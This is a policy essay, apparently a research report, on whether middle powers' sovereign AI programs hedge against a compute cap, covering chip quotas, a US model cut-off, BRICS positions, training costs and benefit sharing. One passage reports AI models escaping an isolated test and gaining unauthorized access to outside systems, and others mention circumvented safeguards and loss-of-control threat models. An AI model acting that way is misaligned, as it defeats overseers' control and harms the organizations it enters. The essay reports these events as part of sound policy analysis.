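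South Korea has the most demanding program of the five. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build models from scratch, aiming for 95% of the performance of the world's best, and planned to eliminate teams in rounds. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver's cloud business, partly because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Excluding foreign components makes sense for a government worried about depending on foreign developers, but it makes little sense as preparation for a compute cap, which would limit the operations used in training regardless of where the components came from. Commercial interest also plays a part. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) lists Naver among the companies that regard AI sovereignty as a business imperative and have sought state support for it.

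The Emirati strategy is mostly about the economy. Its goals are to build the country's reputation as a destination for AI companies, attract skilled people and use AI in public services.

None of these five governments appears to have cited a treaty cap or a halt in an official document as a reason for its AI program. Fear of such limits is very unlikely to have prompted the first French and Emirati strategies, which came out in 2018 and 2019. Calls to stop the largest training runs became prominent only in March 2023, when an open letter asked for a six-month pause. Fear of caps could still have influenced later budgets.

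This silence counts against the hedging argument, but not heavily. CSET's framework has no category for fear of international limits, so someone using it could easily overlook such a fear. A government hedging against a cap would also have a good reason to keep quiet, because saying so would invite others to set an earlier cut-off date. Japanese and West German politicians, by contrast, were open about their dislike of second-class status during the NPT negotiations. But they had a draft treaty to respond to, and no government has yet received a draft cap on AI from Washington and Beijing.

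The official text that comes closest to an objection to caps is a July 2025 statement by BRICS, a group of 11 countries that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. D'Auria, writing for the Brazilian presidency, reports that the statement gives every country, whatever its level of development, the right to benefit from, develop and use AI. The published text also says that global governance of AI must operate under national regulatory frameworks and respect sovereignty. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly recognizes an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Iran and others have quoted it for decades to oppose limits on uranium enrichment. A government could use the BRICS statement in the same way to oppose a compute cap.

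India hosted an AI summit in February 2026. According to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), 91 countries and international organizations endorsed the summit's declaration, which calls for equitably shared benefits and respect for national sovereignty. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the signatories included the United States and China. The text contained no concrete commitments, so countries that would be on opposite sides of a compute cap could all sign it without giving anything up.

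### What the Stanford and Carnegie workshop found

Official documents are a poor guide to private motives, so the views of people who study these programs are useful. Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop for experts from civil society, industry and universities on June 17, 2026. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reports the workshop's findings.

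The memo finds that governments want sovereign AI mainly to get AI suited to local conditions and to manage dependence and what it calls extractivism, in which foreign companies take a country's data or resources and keep most of the profit. Few governments aim for complete self-sufficiency, which most regard as unfeasible. The memo suggests "AI agency" as a better name for the goal, meaning the ability to make choices in the national interest. It predicts that countries will combine guaranteed access to foreign models and chips with some domestic capacity in case that access fails. The domestic part tends to be cheaper models that handle several languages and work with images or sound as well as text.

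Catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or AI agents that escape human control, have not been central to these debates. Many middle powers and emerging economies see such risks as remote. They focus on dangers that would affect them more directly, such as AI displacing informal workers or reducing the value of their labor in global supply chains.

This matters for the hedging argument because fear of catastrophe is the main reason anyone proposes a cap. A government that thinks the danger is remote will probably also think a cap is unlikely and see little need to prepare for one. But if officials believe the danger is exaggerated, they may suspect that the leading states will use it as an excuse to hold others back, and so see a cap as both unjustified and quite possible. The memo does not report this suspicion, but its list of concerns includes "geopolitical subordination",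 which is broad enough to cover it.

The workshop took place five days after the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, while the cut-off was still in force, so dependence was bound to be on everyone's mind. The organizers were also interested mainly in American strategy. Still, the memo draws on research that was already under way, and it describes the cut-off as reinforcing an existing worry. It is a fair summary of expert opinion, but the participants were not government officials, so it does not show what ministers think.

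It also finds a wide gap between ambition and capacity, with many national projects lacking clear funding and technical staff. That is a reason to be careful about inferring motives from announcements. A government may have announced an underfunded model for political reasons, without ever seriously intending it to protect the country from anything.

### Chip quotas by country, January to May 2025

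The Biden administration's chip rule, published on January 13, 2025, is the only cap on AI computing power that a government has written for most of the world's countries. Frazier describes its three tiers. Eighteen countries, including Britain, France, Germany and South Korea, had more or less unrestricted access to American chips. About 25 adversaries already under US arms embargoes could effectively import none. All other countries, including India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, faced a limit on the total number of chips they could import.

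The rule measured chips in a unit called total processing performance and allowed each middle-tier country 790 million units through 2027. An Nvidia H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the quota came to

790,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

A country could double its chip quota by signing a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the quota, and approved companies had separate allowances. The rule also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

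Frazier described the result as a world of "compute-haves" and "compute-have nots", with a large group in between that would get less than it wanted. The European Commission objected at once, because only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said in a joint statement that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. Nvidia's Ned Finkle called the rule misguided.

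The Trump administration announced the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said, among other reasons, that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". A government with less access to compute could have raised the same objection.

DeepSeek's release of a cheap, capable model explains the timing of India's plan to fund its own foundation model at least as well as the chip quota does. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the plan on January 30, 2025, 17 days after the quota rule came out, and in April the government selected a startup called Sarvam to build the model. But the government had opened its tender for the chips in August 2024, before the rule existed. Ten days before the announcement, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released R1, which rivaled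 the best American models, and Vaishnaw referred to DeepSeek's success. A quota on chips is also an odd reason to start training a model, since training ties up chips. The obvious response would have been to import as many as possible before the quota was due to take effect in May.

The United Arab Emirates negotiated with the United States. Two days after the withdrawal, President Trump and President Mohamed bin Zayed announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi running on American chips. The campus would give the Emirates far more computing power than the quota would have allowed, but would also make them more dependent on the United States.

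A rough comparison across the tiers also suggests that the quotas did not drive national programs. If they had, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which were subject to them, should have expanded their programs more than France and South Korea, which were exempt, but they did not. In February 2025 Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private AI investment at a summit in Paris where, as Frazier notes, French officials promoted Mistral heavily. South Korea started its competition after electing a president, Lee Jae-myung, who had campaigned on large AI investments. The withdrawal of the quotas did not lead any of the five to cancel a program, although they might have feared that the quotas would come back.

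This evidence covers only five countries over four months, so it is only a hint, but it is the closest thing we have to an experiment. It suggests that governments responded to an actual cap mostly by complaining and bargaining.

### The cut-off of June 2026

The second episode concerned models rather than chips, and affected close allies as much as anyone else. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. According to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026), the reason was that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards.

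The order took effect immediately, and Americans also lost access to the models, according to The Free Press Journal. Access returned at the start of July, after the department lifted the controls. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the settlement between the company and the administration a fragile truce.

Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reported that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that American regulations could arbitrarily shut down their projects. The Stanford memo found the same reaction more widely. Other governments paid more attention to the United States' ability to turn the new models off than to Washington's stated reason for doing so, which was that the models were dangerous.

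It is hard to attribute any program or budget to the cut-off. Macron had asked for European preference seven months earlier, the Korean competition was nearly a year old, and India had been buying chips since 2025. The cut-off gave the people running these programs a much better argument for them, which may have protected or enlarged their budgets. But a new data center takes years to plan, so little of the effect would be visible by December.

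Stockpiling Nvidia chips, the obvious precaution against quotas, would not have kept a government from losing access to Fable 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic controlled the weights. South Korea insists on training models from scratch, which is more than a government needs to do to protect itself against a cut-off, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy of Qwen.

### The slowdown call of September 2026

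The third episode, the only one about a halt, began with companies. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations, as Mithun MK recounts.

By mid-September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was advocating a coordinated slowdown so that people could better understand the risks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. The proposal was to slow progress in capabilities while safety work caught up. It included no FLOP limit, cut-off date or list of countries, so a government preparing for it would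 not have known what to build or by when.

The White House was unreceptive to tighter AI safety rules. President Trump warned that they could give China an edge, as Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports, while Barack Obama and Kamala Harris called for public oversight. Other governments could reasonably conclude that a compute cap was not close, even though AI was high on the agenda for Trump's next meeting with Xi Jinping.

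BRICS leaders met in New Delhi that same weekend and, on September 12, adopted a declaration recognizing that AI presents "immense opportunities" for growth and development (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). They also asked for more representation of developing countries in global decision-making. Mithun MK points out that the declaration mentioned the risks of AI but proposed no restraint on frontier development.

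The group settled its position before Amodei's call, and the call did not visibly change it, so it would be a mistake to treat the declaration as an answer to him. The right to develop AI dates from the 2025 summit. The foreign ministers of the same countries had already spoken in May of major opportunities and wider access to AI, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). In a joint statement, the countries' science academies also complained that AI capability is concentrated in a few countries and firms (BRICS Science Academies, 2026).

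South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, linked limits on AI to national capacity. He proposed an international mechanism to evaluate AI scientifically, with mandatory reporting of serious incidents and safeguards that strengthen as capability increases. According to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026), he also wanted "simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity" for developing countries.

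President Ramaphosa of South Africa was prepared to accept rules that tighten as models improve, provided that developing countries could build up their own capacity at the same time. That is close to the worry behind the hedging argument. But he was describing a package for governments to negotiate. He did not say that South Africa would start building before the rules were in place, and stronger safeguards need not include a cap on compute.

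China responded by offering to lead the creation of an open-source AI zone for BRICS countries, which Xi announced at the bloc's summit on September 13, according to Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026). BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S* reports that China would cooperate with members on developing and applying large language models, run seminars and training courses, and welcome them into the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body of nearly 30 countries that Beijing has set up. Xi's government also criticized countries that use blacklists, closed ecosystems and technology curbs to disrupt supply chains.

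That criticism was aimed at American export controls, and Indian newspapers understood it that way. *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026), a report in the Hindi daily Jagran, presented the offer as China's reply to Trump's restrictions and noted that India had yet to respond. The joint declaration did not explicitly endorse the plan, but the leaders had adopted the declaration the day before Xi's speech, so the omission is little evidence of whether they liked the idea.

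Most of the offer also predated the slowdown call. China had proposed its cooperation organization in July 2025. Xi announced a China-BRICS center for AI development in 2024, and by September 2026 the center had trained 105 senior officials from 58 countries, as China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) reports.

In the same article, two Chinese scholars explain what they think developing countries want. Jiang Qingquan of Xiamen University of Technology argues that discussions of AI governance have fixated on security risks, and that the world should ensure all countries can access and use AI before it discusses regulation. Jiang Tianjiao, a research fellow in Shanghai, says these countries see developing AI as a way to depend less on developed countries "for technology, computing power and rules".

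Suppliers can withhold technology and computing power, but dependence on other people's rules is a separate concern, and a country that wants to reduce it might well object to a cap written in Washington. However, both men were speaking to a Chinese state newspaper, and it suits China to present itself as the defender of the developing world, even though it would be one of the two countries in charge under a draft like MIRI's.

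China's offer may also have limits. The BRICS platform's summary mentions official commentary suggesting that China should restrict access to the features of its most powerful models. Members of the open-source zone could then be left behind the best Chinese models, much as American allies were left behind when Washington withheld Fable 5.

India's government did not take up the slowdown call. Mithun MK complained that it had built forums, missions and declarations around AI without arguing in public that some technical progress might need to slow. Analysts cited in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (October 1, 2026) explain that India is not yet pushing the frontier, so its more immediate concern is spreading AI through the economy and managing the consequences. If that is how the government sees it, a pause at the frontier would not interfere with India's near-term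 plans. India would still lose the chance to catch up later, which is the loss a hedge is meant to guard against, but there is no sign that New Delhi changed its spending because of that risk.

### What Indians conclude from the nuclear past

Fear of AI caps should be strongest in India, which stayed outside the NPT and spent decades largely cut off from nuclear trade. After India's second round of nuclear tests in 1998, the politician Jaswant Singh defended them in an essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid", and Indian diplomats have used the phrase ever since.

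In a December 2023 article, *Ayes to AI, but with eyes open*, Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in Delhi, argues that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shaped the global nuclear order by excluding the Global South, and that India wants to prevent "AI colonialism" by getting those countries' needs into the rules from the start. He cites two diplomatic examples. India had just hosted a summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, whose declaration promised to include the Global South's needs in AI development, and it had put similar language into a declaration of the G20 group of large economies.

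The foreign-policy scholar C. Raja Mohan drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. According to Civilsdaily's *Why India cannot afford to repeat its nuclear weapons mistakes with AI*, which summarizes his column for Indian civil service exam candidates, he warns against India's habit of claiming to be an exception and looking for a "third way". He thinks India missed chances to cooperate with the United States on technology. He wants it to use its current partnership with Washington, reform its science sector, bring in private companies and accept that agreements between the United States and China will be critical to managing AI.

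Despite their different slogans, both expect the great powers to dominate and want India to help make the rules. They disagree over whether India should speak for the countries that the rules may exclude or win acceptance from the countries that write them.

Neither strategy has fared well since 2023. Raja Mohan's depends on the United States treating India as a partner, and in January 2025 Washington put India in the tier with quotas. The Trump administration withdrew the quotas, but in June 2026 it cut off Indian users along with everyone else. Patil's strategy has produced widely signed declarations that impose no obligations. If the United States and China produced a joint draft, India could cite those declarations, but neither power would have to change the draft.

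Raja Mohan's argument for national capability resembles the hedging argument. He writes that strong domestic capabilities are "critical to making the best out of international cooperation", so a country with good models and engineers should get more from its partners. This argument about bargaining power would hold with or without a cap. Sundeep Waslekar's proposal for a very high limit is the only Indian one that starts from a cap, and it is meant to leave room to catch up rather than to get a model finished before a deadline. None of these writers recommends rushing to build a model, and none speaks for the government.

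### Fear of a cap and fear of a cut-off

Most of what governments have said and done about AI fits a fear that suppliers will cut them off, along with motives unrelated to restrictions, such as growth, language and prestige. Relatively little of it can be explained only by fear of a compute cap.

The models that governments pay for suggest that they are not mainly hedging against a cap. A government preparing for a cap with grandfathering would try to complete the largest possible training run before the limit began. The Stanford memo describes cheap models for neglected languages and markets, which would do almost nothing for a country's rank. South Korea comes closest to aiming at the frontier, but its ministry was willing to drop a strong competitor over a foreign component. A government that cared mainly about its rank when a cap began would have kept that competitor.

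Governments that worry about a frozen ranking express it as demands about the rules, such as the BRICS claim of a right to develop AI and Ramaphosa's request for simultaneous investment. Making these demands requires no spending, whereas a hedge does. The resentment is real, but so far it has led to diplomatic texts and no training runs.

The two fears partly overlap. The US order of June 2026 began with a worry about safeguards, which within three days of the models' release had led to a rule that treated people differently by nationality. A government whose citizens that rule disadvantaged might see a supplier's cut-off for safety reasons and a safety treaty that reserves the best models for a few states as two versions of the same thing. Officials who say they want protection from an American "kill switch" may have both in mind, and public statements do not show which matters more to them.

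The order of events gives slight evidence about whether the programs are a hedge against compute caps. Governments started them before company leaders asked for a slowdown, and none of the five appears to have announced a new one in response. The programs also began before the June cut-off, but governments had for years cited dependence on foreign suppliers as a reason for them, so the cut-off confirmed a fear already in their documents. Those documents expressed no comparable fear that the slowdown call could confirm. A draft treaty with a date in it could quickly create one, because governments would for the first time have something definite to lose.

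## Whether a national model would protect a state under a cap

A country that builds a model before a cap could gain from it later if the treaty let it keep the model. It could also gain if the cap collapsed and its engineers and data centers let it restart quickly, or if other governments found it too capable to leave out and offered it better terms. Each case would require different assets, but the country would nearly always need imported chips.

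### Keeping a model that already exists

A model would be useful to a state after a cutoff date only if the state had finished training it, held the weights itself and owned enough chips to run it. A treaty that follows *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow all of that. But it would also let every other state keep using open-weight models. A national model would therefore improve a state's rank only if it was better than the best open-weight model.

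Few national models would pass that test. South Korea has done unusually well for the money it has spent. Its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Brookings still ranks the Korean models below the best American and Chinese systems. Near-frontier Chinese models are available with open weights, so the best model South Korea could legally run in a halt might well be Chinese.

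A treaty could take away even a strong national model's advantage by setting a cutoff date in the past or, if the halt came late, by letting chips run only approved models.

Losing working chips would be a slower problem. MIRI, in a post about countries that refuse to join its draft treaty, expects those countries' chips to break down and become obsolete while members deny them replacements. Cloud companies typically write off their servers after five or six years, and a halt could last decades. A state outside the treaty would keep its model weights but gradually lose the ability to run the model for many people. A member could buy new chips, so an old model would be most useful to a state that had accepted the treaty.

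### What one large training run costs

A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 140 million hours on a single H100 at the efficiency MIRI assumes. At the 65 rupees an hour that Indian startups pay for public chips, it would cost about 9 billion rupees ($110 million), or 9% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. That price is subsidized and the efficiency assumption is optimistic, but at three times the cost the run would still use only about a quarter of the budget.

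India lacks chips more than money. The table shows how long several sites would take if they worked on nothing else. It assumes that all of India's public chips are H100s. Noetra, a Japanese venture backed by 44 companies and organizations, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. The table counts each Rubin chip as eight H100s, roughly what Nvidia's published speeds imply.

| Site | Capacity in H100s | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's | Time for 10²⁸ FLOP |
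|---|---|---|---|
| Gefion (Denmark) | 1,528 | 10 years | 210 years |
| India's public chips | 38,000 | 5 months | 8 years |
| Noetra (Japan, planned) | 220,000 | 26 days | 17 months |
| Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic | 700,000 | 8 days | 5 months |

So a middle power could train a model with as much compute as Grok 4 used. That would not by itself give it a frontier model, because the leading companies have improved their methods since Grok 4 came out. They also spend heavily on experiments before a large training run, and the $110 million figure excludes that spending.

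Staying at the frontier is far more expensive. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. The total of €30 billion (about $35 billion) would pay for roughly one data center like Amazon's in Indiana. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it for AI. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that middle powers may never catch up if leading models continue to need this much computing power and capital.

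A halt would change this calculation, because one good training run finished just before the cutoff could keep its value for years. But the state would have to guess the date correctly and have the chips and methods in time.

### Restarting if the cap fails

A cap could collapse because a party cheated or because Washington and Beijing fell out. A state that wanted to resume training quickly would need engineers, data, training code, chips, and sites with enough electricity. Its old model would matter less because the model would be out of date.

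If every country resumed training on the same day, the Indiana site could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in eight days, while India would need five months. India would be well ahead of countries that had let their programs lapse, but no closer to the United States than before. Its chips would also be old by then, and the United States could bring back export controls as soon as the treaty ended.

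A treaty could also weaken a state's ability to restart AI development later. A state that withdrew from MIRI's agreement would already have given up its large chip clusters, and limits on research would have kept its engineers from practicing the most useful skills. MIRI wants members to pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, partly so that states outside the agreement would have to offer more to hire them.

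The buildings and grid connections are probably the safest part of the investment. A data center takes years to plan, and there is no obvious reason a treaty that limits chips would require removing the power lines. University groups that train small, permitted models would preserve some of the skills. A government that mainly wants to be able to restart might therefore do better to spend on sites and people than on one large model before the deadline.

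### Being too capable to leave out

MIRI calls it "vital" that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join its proposed agreement. The leading members would first offer these countries inducements, including access to AI technology, and turn to trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans if the inducements failed. A country with many chips could therefore expect a better offer than one with few. A country with a national model but few chips could expect little, because members could wait for its hardware to wear out.

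A state with too much capability could provoke the sabotage or military strikes that MIRI's draft agreement allows. MIRI also points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. A state with enough chips to worry the agreement's members would therefore usually be vulnerable to trade and technology restrictions.

Controlling a component that others need puts a state in a stronger position than having a national model. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players alongside the two leaders because they control crucial parts of the supply chain. A ban on exporting chipmaking machines would have a large gap without the cooperation of the Dutch company ASML. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the memory that AI chips need. Neither the Dutch nor the South Korean position requires a national language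 model. Chatham House recommends that middle powers with industrial strengths specialize in one segment of the supply chain instead of competing in all of them.

This leverage would be greatest before and during the negotiations. In a race, American companies need Dutch machines and Korean memory to build more data centers. Once a halt left many data centers idle, the companies would need less of both, although the members would still want the suppliers to enforce the export ban. The suppliers also can't use their position freely because, as Brookings notes, US rules already apply to some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology.

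### Where the frontier premium makes a difference

How much a national model would protect a state under a cap depends on how good the alternatives to the best models are. In an October 2026 analysis for Carnegie, Winter-Levy and colleagues say that middle powers should watch the speed of progress at the frontier and the frontier premium. They combine these two variables into four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

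In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. Large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, and companies find ways to stop rivals from training cheap models on the outputs of expensive ones. The United States keeps its lead in chips, so its models move further ahead of China's. National security agencies then push to limit who can use them. Allies and companies lobby for tiers of access, but the public gets nothing close to the best systems. The analysis cites early signs of this in June 2026, when Washington held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. It suggests that the best option for some middle powers would be a place in the supply chain that made Washington reluctant to cut them off.

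The authors recommend supply-chain leverage because it is useful in almost every future, and most useful where AI most threatens a middle power's position. They also want governments to keep options open where the right choice is unclear, but they warn against waiting for certainty. They point out that Taiwan would be worse off had it not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. That example supports early bets in general, but Taiwan bet on a component that the rest of the world came to need, and few national models have any prospect of becoming that necessary to other countries.

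The same two variables help to show when a national model would be worth having:

- If the frontier moves fast and the premium is large, an ordinary national model soon falls too far behind to matter, and a frontier one is unaffordable for nearly every state.
- If the premium is small, open models do most of the same work for much less money, whether progress is fast or slow. oiip's *The Great AI Game* argues on these grounds that only the United States and China are in a winner-take-all race, and that other countries can get sufficient AI without training a frontier model.
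- If the premium is large but the frontier moves slowly, a state has time to reach it, and the model stays valuable for longer once it exists.

A cap could create that last situation by stopping the leaders while their best models remained closed. Under a limit like Waslekar's 10²⁸ FLOP, a determined state would then have a fixed target. A limit like MIRI's would produce the same slow frontier and large premium, the conditions in which a national model would help most, but it would forbid anyone to train a model big enough to catch up.

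### Forethought's advice to secure access

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very powerful AI, thinks middle powers would find it very hard to catch up with the United States, so it does not recommend that they run separate frontier programs. Its advice is for a world in which American companies develop superintelligence and the United States could become economically dominant.

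Forethought argues that middle powers should help Washington compete with China and secure continued access to frontier AI in return. They could host secure data centers for American AI companies, which would give those companies some bargaining power against their own government. If a country used the models widely, the companies would lose more by cutting it off. Governments could also buy large stakes in the companies once they are publicly traded. If Washington still refused access, middle powers should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments would now consider.

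Access to frontier AI might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. An AI model needs factories, workers, expert knowledge and customers to produce much of value, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies also compete on price, users would get much of the gain from their models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* similarly concludes that middle powers should focus on adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

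Forethought proposes that middle powers, as a last resort, insist that superintelligence be designed to refuse to help any country crush them. It concedes that this might require the United States to hand over political and military power to AI permanently, and that outsiders would struggle to check that it had done so.

In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra rejects this kind of bargain, in which Europe offers permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks for data centers and then begs for access to the models. She argues that tying European industry to American AI companies would let those companies capture more of it. She has a point that Washington could end such an arrangement, since a European data center full of American chips would still depend on Washington for replacements.

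A cap would also undermine Forethought's plan. The plan relies mainly on the threat that a neglected ally could turn to China, which works only while the two leading states are rivals. If they ran a joint agreement like MIRI's, neither would have much reason to compete for Dutch or Japanese support. Hosting data centers would still be useful, because the chips would at least be on the host's territory, but the host would want to settle who controlled them before any treaty was signed.

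### The case for building together

The best case for building is that middle powers could do it jointly. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) accept that no mid-sized economy can overcome the barriers alone. But they think the existing and planned computing power in Europe and its partners would probably be enough to produce frontier models within the next few years if its owners coordinated. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and some might return for a well-funded project. Under their plan, members would share the expensive early stage of training and make research bets that don't depend on matching American scale. They cite CERN and Airbus as precedents.

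Abecassis and colleagues add that keeping up with a moving frontier would probably require significantly more investment. One estimate from June 2026 puts the cost of an allied frontier project with roughly 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips at about $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for each six months of delay. The $500 billion is 400 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission and 14 times the planned spending on the European gigafactories. The richest middle powers could afford it together, but they would be paying for a model with no clear market. The US government could also block the chip sales or restrict access to the American coding agents that engineers would want to use at the start.

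A high cap would make the project much cheaper. Very roughly half a million Blackwells, a sixth of the number in that estimate, could complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. The partners would also have years to reach that scale while the leaders could not train anything larger. Under MIRI's limit, the whole project would be illegal. Pooling is therefore a reasonable hedge against a high cap or no cap, but it would waste a lot of money if a strict cap were imposed.

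In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht advises middle powers to keep some domestic capability below the frontier and make varied deals for the rest, rather than build frontier models at all costs. This cheaper middle course would help if a supplier cut a country off. Like most national models, and for the same reason, it would do little for the country's rank under a cap.

### Asking for the cap

A middle power that believes superintelligence is near and dangerous might prefer a compute cap to a national model. Some researchers who want to prevent the development of superintelligence argue that middle powers can't win a race to build it or stop the superpowers by acting alone. They expect such a race to end in one country dominating all the others, humans losing control of AI, or a major war that a losing side starts while it still can.

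A middle power's remaining choice is then to side with a superpower, which these researchers call the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the superpower wins the race without a devastating war, keeps control of its AI, and then respects its ally's independence, although nothing could force it to. A national model well behind the frontier would not improve these odds.

Their alternative is a coalition of middle powers that pushes everyone else into a ban. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population, so no state would have to confront a superpower alone. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, members would jointly tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally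 complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right to self-defense. The designers hope that each new member would make it harder to stay out, until one superpower joined to avoid being isolated and the others followed.

A coalition could meet the thresholds on paper. At market exchange rates, the European Union and India together have roughly 21% of world GDP and 23% of the world's people. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia would easily have enough GDP but less than a tenth of the population. So the coalition needs India or several other large developing countries, and many of their governments regard catastrophic AI risk as remote. India did not take up even the company leaders' call for a slowdown.

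GDP and population are also poor measures of what the coalition could do to a superpower. The Netherlands and South Korea could slow American chip supplies by themselves, while a much larger group without them would have to rely on ordinary trade sanctions. A better trigger might also include control of the chip supply chain.

Critics of the plan point out that the United States could push members out one at a time. Brookings lists some of its tools, including license conditions on advanced chips, tougher terms in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through security relationships. Washington may already be discouraging independent groups. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative whose signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. Under the draft, states cannot combine it with "duplicative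 initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. A coalition formed to penalize American AI companies would conflict with those expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

The coalition's designers concede that the first version of their plan does not deal with this. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, and say that the governments involved would have to be deeply convinced of the danger. Penalties might hold a coalition together once it was large, but they would be less effective at the beginning, when a government would take a threat from Washington more seriously than one from a handful of middle powers.

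Another objection is that American or Chinese leaders might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at decisive advantage if they thought superintelligence was two to five years away. The designers largely agree, which is why they include a right to self-defense. They think sanctions could slow the superpowers' programs and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. But a middle power that threatened an American data center would risk war with a much stronger country that is often its own protector.

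The plan looks more plausible if the superpowers could come to want a halt themselves. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine the common assumption that a moratorium on superintelligence must go against a superpower's interests, and finds that it need not. A coalition might then only have to encourage Washington and Beijing toward an agreement they already had reasons to consider, which would be much easier than forcing them into one.

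## What a benefit-sharing deal could offer

If a national model would do little for most states under a cap, their governments may ask what the leading states would give them for accepting the cap. They could have four complaints about an agreement that kept a few countries ahead. Foreign companies would earn most of the income from AI, and suppliers could cut these governments' countries off. States with stronger AI could threaten them. The treaty would also make their lower standing official.

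Benefit sharing could give these states resources for developing AI, the use of finished systems, or money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes these three options. Some supporters want faster growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to develop and regulate technology without undue outside control, which Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination. Leading states may mainly want allies and customers. These aims can conflict, because a country that relies on American AI may grow faster but is easier for Washington to pressure.

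A compute cap adds another conflict, because what a have-not state would most like to receive, such as chips and model weights, is often what the cap is meant to contain.

### Use of models, and the models themselves

The simplest offer is access to a leading model through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model), while the model stays on its developer's computers. Because users never hold the weights, the developer can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. A hospital in Kenya could use the same system as one in California. This access helps with lost income but makes dependence worse.

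Price is one obstacle to using AI in poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues calculated that in early 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Moderate use of a leading model through an API cost about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were falling fast, and companies could charge poorer countries less, as Netflix and Microsoft do, although users elsewhere might disguise their location to get the discount. Governments could also subsidize access, as donors do for vaccines. The United States has done little of this so far. Its Export-Import Bank approved less than $8 million in financing for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. About a third of the world's people also lack reliable internet access, so cheaper models would not help them much until someone built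 the networks.

Dennis and colleagues also consider whether such an offer would be redundant, since AI companies already want foreign customers. Access is worth bargaining for only if a state might otherwise lose it or get a worse version. Either is easier to imagine after the American cut-off of June 2026.

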